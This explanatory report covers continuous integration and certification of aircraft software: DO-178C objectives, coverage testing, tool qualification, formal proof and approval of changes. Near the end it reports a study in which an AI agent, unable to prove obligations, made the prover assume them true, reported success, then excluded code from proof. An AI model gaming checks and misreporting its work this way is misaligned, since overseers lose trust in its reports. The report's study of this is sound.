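# Continuous integration, continuous deployment and safe updates for safety-critical aircraft software

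## How aircraft software is approved and how continuous delivery works

Safety-critical aircraft software is onboard code whose failure could injure people or destroy the aircraft. It moves the control surfaces, regulates the engines and displays the pilots' instruments. Aviation authorities approve this software as part of the aircraft's design, and a manufacturer that changes it must show that the new version is safe before airlines may fly with it. That can take months or years. By contrast, many companies that run websites release new versions several times a day through a pipeline, the automated chain of build, test and release steps that each change passes through.

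### One change on its way to a website

Suppose a developer at a travel-booking company notices that the site adds up fares wrongly when a customer pays in two currencies. She corrects a few lines in her own copy of the code, a colleague reviews the correction, and she merges it into the copy all the developers share. The merge starts the pipeline. A server builds the program, translating the source code into a form computers can run, and then runs perhaps several thousand tests on it. Some tests check a single function, and others check that the parts still work together. If any test fails, the server rejects the change and the developer finds out within minutes.

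A version that passes the tests is stored, and the company usually releases it in stages. One server in a hundred switches to the new version while the rest keep the old one, and monitoring software compares the two for errors, delays and abandoned bookings. If the new version performs well, more servers switch to it. If it performs worse, the operators send all traffic back to the previous version, which is called rollback. Rollback takes minutes and requires nothing from customers, but it does not always undo all the damage. For example, the faulty version may have written wrong fares into a database that somebody then has to repair. Because a mistake that the tests miss reaches few people for a short time, the company can do part of its testing on live customers.

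Engineers use three similar terms for different degrees of automation. Continuous integration means merging small code changes often, with an automatic build and test each time. Continuous delivery also keeps every tested version ready for release, but a person decides when to release it. Continuous deployment releases every version that passes the automatic tests, without a person's approval. People often use "CI/CD" for all three, so the abbreviation doesn't make clear whether a person approves each release.

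### The type certificate and the hazard classes

Before an aircraft enters airline service, its manufacturer applies to an authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), for a type certificate, which is the authority's approval of the design. The approval covers a particular version of the software, along with the structure and the wiring. An individual aircraft is airworthy if it conforms to the approved design and is fit for safe flight. An aircraft with unapproved software does not meet the first condition, however good the software is.

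To get an airliner certified, the applicant has to work out what happens if each of the aircraft's functions stops or misbehaves, in every phase of flight and in good and bad weather. Engineers call each outcome a failure condition and classify it by severity, from no safety effect, such as loss of the seat-back films, to catastrophic, such as loss of control of the aircraft. The current US rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), sets the permitted likelihood of a failure condition according to its severity, but only in words such as "remote". The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular issued with the rule, gives the numbers and describes one acceptable way of meeting the rule.

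| Hazard class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Guideline per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
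| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion or less |

Each figure is an average, the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so the last row does not limit catastrophes for the aircraft as a whole to one per billion hours.

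The FAA explains the origin of the one-in-a-billion limit in an appendix to the circular. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that about a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted to keep the total rate of system-related accidents below one per ten million hours. Because adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. The FAA has kept this limit because the safety record achieved with it has been acceptable, but it does not accept the number as sufficient proof on its own. If experience indicates that a catastrophic condition can occur, a calculation that puts it below one in a billion does not satisfy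 the rule. The rule also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the failure.

Flight tests cannot confirm a rate this low, because a thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to log a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and how the parts back each other up.

### Software levels

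That method works for pumps and relays but not for software, which does not wear out. Software misbehaves because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, and it will do so again whenever the same conditions return. Redundancy protects less against these mistakes than against hardware failures, because three flight computers running the same program share its mistakes. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors from failures. It also accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, so it instead recognises development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences would be worse.

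The system safety assessment assigns each program one of five software levels, as *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains. The levels match the hazard classes: A if the program's misbehaviour could cause or contribute to a catastrophic condition, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. The level determines how much of DO-178C applies. This document, which the main aviation authorities accept, sets objectives for developing and verifying airborne software. In *Beyond Tradition*, Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar (2023) count 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. The largest drop is between C and D, so a team that can keep a function out of the upper three levels avoids most of the work.

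The software level determines how much work the developers must do and document, and nobody converts that work into a failure rate. DO-178C, in a passage that *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces, states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". The limit of one in a billion per hour applies to a failure condition of the aircraft. Because levels and hazard classes line up closely, many people wrongly conclude that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics, prints that figure beside Level A in its introduction to DO-178C. Ribeiro and colleagues also wrongly describe the levels as depending partly on a component's failure rate.

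It is not known whether the work achieves such a rate anyway. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), a paper on the previous edition of the document, found no public evidence of the defect rate that Level A achieves, or of any difference in defect rates between the levels. It cites one comparison using static analysis, which searches code for faults without running it, that found similar rates of anomalies in Level A and Level B programs. The accident record up to then was nonetheless very good. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and no investigation had blamed a software failure for the loss of an airliner carrying passengers.

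The same paper also describes cases in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified but the requirements were unsafe, including one in which a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. The first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened four years after the paper appeared. In that crash, flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down, as it was designed to do. DO-178C mainly guards against code that departs from its requirements, so it can miss unsafe requirements, as can a pipeline that tests each new version against those requirements.

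### DO-178C as one accepted route

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C, which is not itself law, as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software complies with the airworthiness rules. An applicant must either follow it in all applicable respects or first persuade the authority of the merits of another means. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* takes the same position in very similar wording, so an applicant can largely use the same evidence with both authorities.

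Ribeiro and colleagues found no rule in DO-178C that dictates the order of work, although much of the industry believes it requires the waterfall method, in which a team completes the requirements, design, code and tests one after another. The document requires a company to set out in advance, in five plans, how it will work, and then to follow those plans and produce the evidence. The belief may come from the 1985 edition, since their history of the document lists the waterfall among that edition's themes. The 1992 edition made room for other methods. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that teams would have to adapt agile methods (short cycles of work with frequent changes of plan) considerably to fit DO-178C.

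At least one company has developed software in short cycles at Level A, the highest level. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compares that project with a similar one run as a waterfall. The short-cycle project needed 76% less effort per requirement and still met the Level A objectives. With only two projects, differences between the teams or the products could account for some of that gap. Umer also reports a problem directly relevant to frequent releases, which is that verification took more effort because the team repeated parts of it in every cycle.

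So the waterfall model persists for practical reasons. Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva (2025), in *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations*, point to compliance documents, which companies still produce mostly by hand at the end of a project. A team that works this way can hardly release every two weeks, even if the standard permits it.

### Where the two systems conflict

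Developers can merge and test code internally twenty times a day without causing trouble with the authorities. DO-178C's rules on change control concern baselines, the recorded sets of versions that serve as a reference for later work, and the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, notes that "temporary or exploratory baselines are not under the purview of DO-178C". *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* (2020) describes a research institute that does continuous integration this way, with automatic simulations, unit tests and static analysis. The institute used discarded desktop computers as servers, so money is not what holds the practice back.

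Continuous delivery conflicts with aircraft approval at the point of release. In continuous delivery, releases are easy to make and reverse, so the company puts a version into use, watches it, and withdraws it if it performs badly. Airworthiness approval applies to one identified configuration, which an authority, or an organisation to which the authority has delegated the task, has accepted based on evidence about that configuration. Changing even one line of code creates a different configuration. The old evidence may still hold for nearly all of it, but somebody has to show that it does. For any modification to a certificated aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety assessment. The outcome may be a single statement that the old assessment still applies if the change is simple, or a new plan for showing compliance if it is large.

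Staged release is the hardest continuous delivery practice to apply to aircraft. A website can release a new version to one per cent of its users first and gather evidence that tests could not provide. The first aircraft to receive a new version may be carrying two hundred people, so the evidence has to come before release. A few weeks of trouble-free flying by part of a fleet also provide almost no evidence about a failure condition that must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

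Continuous deployment is therefore incompatible with this system, because by definition it removes the decision that airworthiness depends on. Continuous delivery is compatible in principle, since a manufacturer could keep every tested version ready for approval as long as the evidence is ready too. *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (2021) concludes that the pipeline would then have to automate the safety assessment as well as the tests. Acceptance would still be a human judgement, and the literature reviewed in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) includes complaints that certification audits are subjective and hard to predict.

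### Why anyone wants faster updates

Slow approval is itself a safety risk, because aircraft keep flying with a known fault until the correction arrives. In 2015 the FAA ordered operators of the Boeing 787 to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at regular intervals, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and all the generators could then shut down together. Restarting the aircraft kept the fleet safe while Boeing prepared new software. A security flaw is harder to manage with a temporary measure like this, because an attacker who learns of it can choose when to exploit it.

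Airlines also want new functions. Umer observes that requirements change during development however carefully engineers write them at the start, and that late changes in a waterfall project are difficult and costly. For functions that use a trained model, every flight can yield data for training a better model, so the installed version starts to fall behind what engineers could build almost as soon as they freeze it for approval.

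## The evidence each release needs, and how much of it a pipeline can produce

Every version of aircraft software needs its own certification evidence, so a manufacturer that wants to release more often has to produce that evidence more often. The evidence consists of the requirements, reviews, tests, traces and records that show how the version meets its DO-178C objectives. A server can regenerate some of it within minutes of a merge. Much of the rest records somebody's judgement, and a server can only prepare the material for that person to review.

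### What a release has to contain

More than half of the DO-178C objectives at the top three software levels concern verification, according to a count by Ribeiro and colleagues. Some objectives require independence, meaning that a tool or a person other than the item's author must check it.

| Software level | Objectives | Verification objectives | Objectives requiring independence | Strictest structural coverage |
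|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 43 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | 69 | 41 | 18 | Decision |
| C | 62 | 34 | 5 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 9 | 2 | None |

At Levels C and D, only the quality assurance objectives require independence. At Level A, 25 verification objectives require it too, including the check that the source code does what its requirements specify. A pipeline can enforce this requirement by blocking a merge until a second person approves it, and can record who approved it and when, but it cannot show whether that person read the change carefully.

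Engineers turn the system requirements that the software has to fulfil into high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do. They then refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. DO-178C calls for trace data that links each level of requirements to the next, down to the source code, and links the requirements to test cases, test procedures and results. The links have to work in both directions, so that a reviewer can find the code and tests for any requirement and the requirement that justifies any piece of code. Code without such a requirement may do something nobody intended.

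Engineers write the tests from the requirements and include abnormal inputs, such as readings from a broken sensor. They have to run some tests on the target computer, the type that the aircraft carries, because its processor, memory and timing can cause errors that never appear on a desktop machine. A pipeline can run these tests on a rack of target computers, but an avionics supplier may own only a few test rigs and can't add more as quickly as a web company can rent servers. Engineers may therefore have to wait to test a change.

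The release also needs a configuration index, which lists the exact version of everything in the release. Another index lists the compilers, tools and computers the team used, so engineers can rebuild and retest the program years later. Problem reports record known faults and what the team did about them, and an accomplishment summary compares the work done with the work planned.

Authorities usually review a project four times, a practice that Ribeiro and colleagues trace to an international group of certification authorities. The reviews take place when the plans are ready, when the team has written and reviewed at least half of the code, when it has done the same for at least half of the tests, and at the end. DO-178C does not specify how closely an authority must be involved. If the FAA chooses not to be involved, an applicant meets the objectives for dealing with the authority by producing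 the specified data, but must still provide any other evidence on request. A small update therefore need not wait for four reviews, but its evidence must be just as complete.

### A worked example of coverage

Tests based on requirements can show that a program does what it should, but they cannot show that it does nothing else. Hayhurst (2001) gives this as the reason for structural coverage in a tutorial on DO-178B, the previous edition, whose coverage rules DO-178C kept. Engineers run the requirements-based tests and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Coverage thus measures the tests, and Hayhurst warns against treating it as a way of testing.

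DO-178C uses three measures of test coverage, each stricter than the last. Statement coverage means that the tests have run every statement at least once. Decision coverage means that every decision, such as the expression after an "if", has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition, a separate true-or-false term within a decision, can change the outcome on its own. Only Level A software needs MC/DC.

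Suppose a program extends the spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft, if "(A and B) or C" is true. A means the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight, B means the engines are at idle, and C means the pilot has pulled the spoiler lever. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but tests 1 to 4 below are enough for MC/DC. The program has no condition D yet, so column D and test 5 do not apply.

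| Test | A: weight on wheels | B: engines at idle | C: lever pulled | D: hydraulic pressure normal (added later) | Spoilers extend? | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True | Yes | Reference for tests 2, 3 and 5 |
| 2 | False | True | False | True | No | A matters (compare test 1) |
| 3 | True | False | False | True | No | B matters (compare test 1) |
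| 4 | True | False | True | True | Yes | C matters (compare test 3) |
| 5 | True | True | False | False | No | D matters (compare test 1) |

Tests 1 and 2 alone would achieve decision coverage. A program that checked only A, ignoring the engines and the lever, would pass both but fail test 3. MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions, as LDRA, which sells testing tools, notes. Six conditions need at least seven tests, while testing every combination would take 64. A NASA software handbook recommends MC/DC for the many cases in which testing every combination is impractical.

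Suppose engineers then decide that the spoilers should extend only when hydraulic pressure is normal, which changes the decision to "((A and B) or C) and D". The first four tests keep their expected results and their values for A, B and C, but each procedure must now also set D to true. The added condition also requires a new test, Test 5. The team must revise the requirement, update the traces and review all of these changes before the new results count as evidence.

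Software can do much of this work. A coverage tool identifies the missing combinations, and *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) presents a way to choose the smallest set of test cases when each condition appears only once in an expression. The expected results still have to come from the requirements.

Full coverage can also coexist with a serious mistake. If the programmer had misplaced the brackets in the original decision and written "A and (B or C)", tests 1 to 4 would all have passed, and they would have achieved full MC/DC on the faulty code. The spoilers would then ignore the pilot's lever in flight, when A is false. Someone testing the requirement that the lever works in flight would catch this at once, whereas someone choosing tests only to raise the coverage figure might not. (For an AI function, whose behaviour depends mostly on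 numbers learned in training, code coverage says even less.)

When the tests don't run some of the code, an engineer has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, the code may be left over and need removing, or it may belong to an option this aircraft does not use. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes this work on drone software at Level B. A tool measured the coverage, but closing the gaps took careful planning and repeated testing.

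### What a pipeline can do alone

The next table shows how the work divides for the ten groups of objectives at Level A. The division is approximate because DO-178C does not sort its objectives this way.

| Group of objectives | Number at Level A | What a pipeline can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 7 | Very little | Write the plans and agree them with the authority |
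| Development | 7 | Build the executable program | Settle the requirements and design |
| Checking the requirements | 7 | Find missing links and inconsistent terms | Judge whether the requirements are right |
| Checking the design | 13 | Find missing links and broken design rules | Judge whether the design meets the requirements |
| Checking the code and its integration | 9 | Check coding rules, estimate memory use and timing | Review the code against its requirements |
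| Testing the executable program | 5 | Run the tests and compare the results | Write the tests and explain failures |
| Checking the tests | 9 | Measure coverage | Review the tests and resolve gaps |
| Configuration management | 6 | Identify, store and retrieve every version | Decide which changes to accept |
| Quality assurance | 5 | Collect records | Audit the work independently |
| Dealing with the authority | 3 | Assemble the files | Reach agreement |

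A pipeline can automatically meet roughly 15 of the 71 objectives once people have written and approved the tests. These include the test runs, the coverage measurements and most of configuration management. Another 15 cover planning, quality assurance and dealing with the authority. A pipeline cannot meet these because they consist of commitments, audits and agreements between people. For the remaining 40 or so, it can prepare material for a human reviewer. For example, it can show that a requirement is linked to a test, but an engineer has to decide whether the test checks the requirement.

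Many companies have not yet automated even the parts of evidence production that a machine could handle. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, which draws on interviews with 18 experts, reports slow adoption of techniques for producing evidence automatically.

### When the pipeline's own tools need qualification

Rapita Systems explains that a team must qualify a tool, meaning show that it can be trusted, if the tool's output helps to meet an objective and nobody verifies that output. For example, if a server compares test results with the expected values and reports that every test passed, the team must qualify the server's software unless an engineer checks the comparison.

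The rules for qualifying tools are in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. According to *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells compilers and proof tools, the text of DO-330 was adapted from DO-178. DO-330 has five qualification levels, and a tool's level depends on the software level and the harm the tool could do. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft, so if its output for Level A software goes unchecked, it needs the most demanding level, which takes work comparable to that for Level A software itself. A coverage tool can only fail to reveal an error, so the least demanding level is enough. Stricter rules apply to a verification tool if the team uses its results to justify dropping another check. Compilers usually don't need qualification because the tests run the compiled program.

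In a certified project, updating a qualified tool creates work, because qualification applies to a particular version of the tool, used for a stated purpose in a known environment. After an update, engineers have to work out what changed, repeat the affected tests of the tool and revise its records. For a coverage tool, requalification may mean little more than running the supplier's test kit on the company's own servers. For a code generator, it can resemble a small Level A software project. A new compiler may need no qualification, but it can produce a different executable from the same source code, and then the team has to test the aircraft software again.

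The FAA's rules also discourage some companies from changing their tools. A company may keep using processes accepted under the previous edition, DO-178B, for new projects only if it makes no significant changes to its development environment. A Tech Briefs article on Open-DO, an open-source initiative for certifiable software, calls the industry's reluctance to change certified software the "Big Freeze". It also argues that continuous integration suits DO-178 well because frequent tests based on requirements find errors early.

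A team can reduce the qualification work by using a small, qualified program to check the output of a large, unqualified one. It can then update the large program freely and requalify only when the checker changes.

### Attempts at continuous certification

Several groups have tried to build up the evidence during development instead of at the end, an approach they call continuous certification. Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe in detail a design they developed over three years with specialists from one aerospace company. One of their tools runs whenever a developer asks to merge a change. It takes new requirements from a tagged file, enters them in the company's requirements database, generates a design document and updates the trace tables. At the end of a work cycle, another tool gathers the release's files and produces the configuration index.

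So far, these tools cover only the requirements document and the configuration index. People still write and review the requirements, design, code and tests. They also check the package at the end of every stage and validate the final one by hand. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that automation drastically reduces manual effort, but they did not time the work with and without the tools. They also call the remaining documents trivial, which seems optimistic because these include the verification results and the accomplishment summary, in which engineers have to explain failed tests and departures from the plan.

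*Framework and tooling proposals for Agile certification of safety-critical embedded software* (Baron and Louis, 2023), from the French public research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, describes a similar process built from free, ready-made tools and tried on an industrial case. Developers manage the work through tickets, which are small recorded tasks that a team can track from request to completion. Umer, reviewing the framework, writes that the case showed potential for lower costs, which is a weaker result than a measured saving. He also lists obstacles that better tools would not remove, including the initial investment, caution among people involved in audits and a shortage of engineers trained in these methods.

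*DevOps for Airborne Software* (Zaeske and Durak, 2022) describes a demonstrator built to try out several techniques from outside aviation. Zaeske and Durak wrote tests as readable descriptions of behaviour, which keeps each test close to its requirement. They used Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many memory errors, and Nix, a build system that records the exact inputs to each build, which helps engineers reproduce it later. The book reports first experiences and ends with a list of what is still missing, so it is evidence only of feasibility.

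*Automating DO-178C Verification & Security Compliance in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (Bhagwat, Changappa and Nath, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, focuses on checks that need no human judgement. Whenever a developer checks in code, the pipeline compiles it, applies the coding rules, and measures its length and the number of independent paths through it. It also compares checksums to confirm that the target computer holds the program that the server built. Tests run daily, and the pipeline notifies the people responsible when it finds a violation. The paper describes this as thorough validation "without manual intervention", but these checks address only a small part of DO-178C. For example, a program can satisfy every coding rule and still implement the wrong requirement. The paper's summary also calls the reduction in manual effort significant but gives no figure for it.

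*CertiA360* (Macedo, Fernandes and Ribeiro, 2025) presents a tool that maps the requirements, code and tests a requested change would affect, giving engineers a starting point for change impact analysis. Aerospace specialists who commented on the design thought it could save work. The tool is still a proof of concept without DO-330 qualification, and the paper leaves validation on real projects to later work.

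In Umer's comparison of two Level A projects, the one that worked in short cycles needed less effort per requirement, found defects 75% faster and fixed them 78% faster. But Umer changed the team's whole way of working, including its roles and how it organised testing, and he lists automated pipelines and documents among the improvements still to make. His figures therefore cannot show how much time automated evidence saves. They do suggest that it might help most with repeated verification, which was the part of the work that grew. Umer notes, however, that Ribeiro's group reported less verification overhead after a similar change on an earlier Level A project.

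### Formal proof

The clearest figure for time saved on each release comes from formal proof, which uses mathematics to show that a program meets a specification. In a 2004 pilot programme, engineers at Dassault Aviation used Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs, to replace some tests of how business-jet flight-control software handles abnormal inputs. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) quotes their estimate that this saved "roughly a person-month per flight software release". The saving recurs because the team must repeat this verification for every version. The estimate is the company's own, from one programme, and may not carry over to others.

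Suppose a function must keep the spoiler angle between 0 and 60 degrees. A tester would try some commands, including a few outside that range. An engineer using proof writes the limit as a mathematical condition on the function's output. A tool then combines the code and the condition into proof obligations, which are statements that must all be true for the function to respect the limit on every possible input. Solvers try to prove each one automatically. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (2025) explains that a solver may fail to prove an obligation even when the code is correct, because it lacks an annotation it needs.

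DO-333, another companion to DO-178C, explains how an applicant can use proofs as certification evidence. The FAA accepts it only with DO-178C, and the applicant's plan must specify which objectives from each document apply to which parts of the software. For some programs on the A380, A400M and A350, Airbus has used proofs instead of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. According to *Software is infrastructure*, Collins Aerospace has used related methods to automate some peer review and test generation, and Rolls-Royce has used them to generate test cases.

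A pipeline can repeat a proof after every merge, and if the specification has not changed, a successful proof covers the new code as fully as the earlier proof covered the old code. Some testing on the target computer is still necessary, because a proof about source code does not show that the compiler translated it correctly or that the processor runs it in time. A proof also cannot reveal that the specification is wrong.

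### Language models as authors of evidence

Engineers have long had to write most specifications, proofs and traces by hand. Language models can now draft all of them, and how much work reviewers still have to do depends largely on how well another program can check the drafts.

Traces are hard to check in this way. If someone deletes or merges a requirement, an old link can remain and point to the wrong place. *TVR* (2025) describes such links and uses language models to validate and recover links between car requirements. A model can flag a link as possibly wrong, but an engineer has to confirm the error. Badly written requirements may make the flags less reliable, and *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) finds that most earlier research ignored this problem or treated it as noise.

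*ReqToCode* (2026) proposes preventing broken links instead of repairing them. A generator turns each requirement into a named element of the programming language, and developers refer to that element in their code and tests. When a requirement changes, the build first produces warnings and later fails if nobody responds. Every build therefore shows missing and outdated links, although a developer can still refer to a requirement in code that doesn't implement it.

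Tests present a similar difficulty. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares five language models with GraphWalker, a conventional test generator that works from a model of how a system should behave. A computer can easily measure how much of the system model the tests cover, but a reviewer still has to confirm that each expected result agrees with the requirement, because a test that expects the wrong result will pass faulty code.

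For proofs, someone first has to translate the requirements into mathematics. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, used language models to translate 79 requirements for spacecraft control software. Their system looks up technical terms in a dictionary built partly from the project's interface tables, and the model then rewrites each requirement to fit a fixed template. Ordinary rules then turn the template into a formula without a language model. About 85% of the resulting properties were correct, and the system found 88% of those it should have found. Nothing marks the incorrect properties, so an engineer has to check all of them and look for any that are missing.

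An example from the paper shows how easily a reviewer could miss an error. One requirement applies after a spacecraft has rotated at less than 0.15 degrees per second for 44.8 seconds, and the software tracks this time with a counter called dwCount. Ma and colleagues translate the condition in one place as dwCount being greater than 44.8 seconds, and in another as the opposite, dwCount being less than or equal to 44.8 seconds. This may be only a slip in the paper, but both versions look plausible to someone who does not know the software.

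Small models may not be able to do this kind of work at all. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on requirements from a Lockheed Martin benchmark and the matching C code, using a verification program for the checking. It leaves out the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run locally, because that model failed every task.

Once a specification exists, a prover can check the rest of a model's work. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for proof. The agents wrote the code, specifications and proofs, while a human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results. The final collection had 77,700 lines of code, including one human-written component, and the prover confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations. For one encryption component,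 supervision took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in human time, but bases this on that single comparison and calls it illustrative.

The proofs did not catch every error. For most modules, they established only that the program would not fail in certain ways while running, such as by reading outside its memory. In one program, an agent put two values in the wrong order when calculating encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered their order, and the error appeared only when the program exchanged data with OpenSSH, a widely used program that follows the same standard. Makers of a new flight-control function will rarely have an independent program like this to test against, so they would have to rely more on reviewing the specification.

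An agent also got around the checks. When it could not prove some obligations, it inserted instructions that made the prover assume they were true, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded pieces of code from proof altogether. Some exclusions were legitimate, which made an automatic ban impractical, so a person had to review them. The ten-step method in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), for another programming language designed for proof, also combines the prover with tests and human review.

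In a certified project, the team would not have to qualify the language model if a qualified prover or a human reviewer verified everything the model produced. The team could then switch to a newer model without further qualification work. Philipp's team changed from one company's model to another's partway through its work and noticed no difference in quality.

Independence is a harder problem. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. DO-178C, published in 2011, does not settle whether a second run of the same model counts as an independent check. Two runs may well make the same mistakes, as three flight computers running the same program do. Until authorities decide, it is safer for a manufacturer to have a person write or review the specification and the expected test results, even if a model writes everything else.

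## Getting a change approved and limiting what must be checked again

A new version of approved software is legally a change to the aircraft's type certificate. How long approval takes depends mostly on who may approve the change and on how much of the old evidence is still valid.

### Minor and major changes

The US and European rules on changes are both called Part 21 and classify changes in almost the same way. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Nearly all other changes are major.

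EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, which combines the European rules with guidance on applying them, is more specific about software. If a failure of the function could have a major, hazardous or catastrophic effect, the manufacturer should classify any change to Level A or Level B executable code as major, unless the change only varies a parameter within an already verified range. A change to Level C code is major under this guideline only if it is deep, such as re-engineering the program for a new processor.

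The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), which guided the agency's engineers until 2018, ruled out classifying a change as minor by counting lines of code. Its examples of possible minor changes include reformatting maintenance information and adjusting a gain, a number that sets how strongly a system responds, within a range that engineers have tested and the FAA has approved.

A manufacturer also cannot avoid newer safety rules by splitting a large change into small ones. A change must normally meet the airworthiness rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval, which may be stricter than the rules the aircraft originally met. The FAA allows a change that is not "significant" to meet older rules, but the Code of Federal Regulations requires the agency to consider each change together with all previous relevant design changes, so a long series of small releases could add up to a significant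 change. A change is automatically significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.

### Who may approve a change

In Europe, EASA approves changes itself unless the company holds a design organisation approval, which means EASA recognises that the company can design aircraft or modifications and check its own work. Under EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, such a company may classify changes, approve minor ones and approve "certain major changes", all within its terms of approval. The EU added the power to approve these major changes in 2019. The Official Journal of the European Union (2019) cites experience with the existing privileges and a wish to reduce administrative work as the reasons.

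With these privileges, the company does not have to wait for EASA's signature, but it must still produce the same evidence, in documents as detailed as those EASA would expect if it approved the change itself. Where a change needs new compliance work, somebody must verify that work independently. An authorised signatory must also accept each classification, and EASA can check samples of the records.

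According to the FAA, a type certificate holder in the United States classifies its own changes as minor or major. Certain applicants may approve minor changes before sending the agency any supporting data. For a major change, the applicant must submit the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply, and certify that it has met the requirements.

The FAA can delegate much of the review to designees, who may be individual engineers or a unit inside the manufacturer that holds an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Members of an ODA unit work for the manufacturer but act for the FAA when they find that a design complies, whereas a European design organisation approves a change in its own name. Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of ODA units in 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes.

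The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) tells the agency's engineers to base their involvement on factors such as the software level, the novelty of the design, and the experience of the applicant and its designees. A company that makes regular, similar releases could therefore expect fewer reviews than one that makes a novel release every few years.

A manufacturer can fly new software on a test aircraft before the change is approved. In Europe, a design organisation with the right privileges can set the conditions for such flights and issue the permit itself. This arrangement is aviation's closest equivalent to a website's staged release, but it doesn't cover ordinary airline service.

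### One added condition, followed to approval

In the spoiler example, engineers added a condition to a Level A function so that the spoilers extend only when hydraulic pressure is normal. They wrote the new test as one row in a table. Getting the change approved takes much longer because DO-178C requires engineers to verify both the modified software and everything the modification affects.

In AC 20-115D, its circular on DO-178C, the FAA asks an applicant who modifies software approved under an earlier edition of the standard to start by looking for safety-related problems the old version has had in service and planning how to resolve them. The applicant may keep using the earlier edition if it has maintained the original plans, processes and tools, so a single change to a program from the 1990s does not by itself require full compliance with DO-178C.

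The next step is the change impact analysis, a documented study of what a change affects and what engineers must therefore verify again. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recommends that the analysis identify the approved version on which the new one builds, the problem reports the new version will close and any functions it adds. The main findings for the spoilers might look like this (the timings are invented).

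| Area | Effect of the new condition | Work for the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Spoilers must stay retracted at low pressure | Revise the requirement and its traces, and look for conflicts with other requirements |
| Data flow | The program reads a pressure value from another computer | Check the units, the update rate and the response to a missing value |
| Control flow | The program can now refuse the pilot's command | Retest functions that rely on the spoilers, such as automatic braking |
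| Timing | The longest run rises from 17.9 to 18.1 milliseconds in a 20-millisecond cycle | Repeat the timing analysis |
| Memory | The program needs a few more bytes | Confirm the remaining margin |
| Tools | The compiler and its settings stay the same | Confirm the versions |

The extra 0.2 milliseconds reduces the spare time from 10.5% of the cycle to 9.5%. The FAA gave a timing margin below 10% and a memory margin below 5% as examples of changes that could harm safety. It dropped these figures when it cancelled the order's chapter on change impact analysis in 2018. The 2017 best practices have no such thresholds, so a company now has to justify its own.

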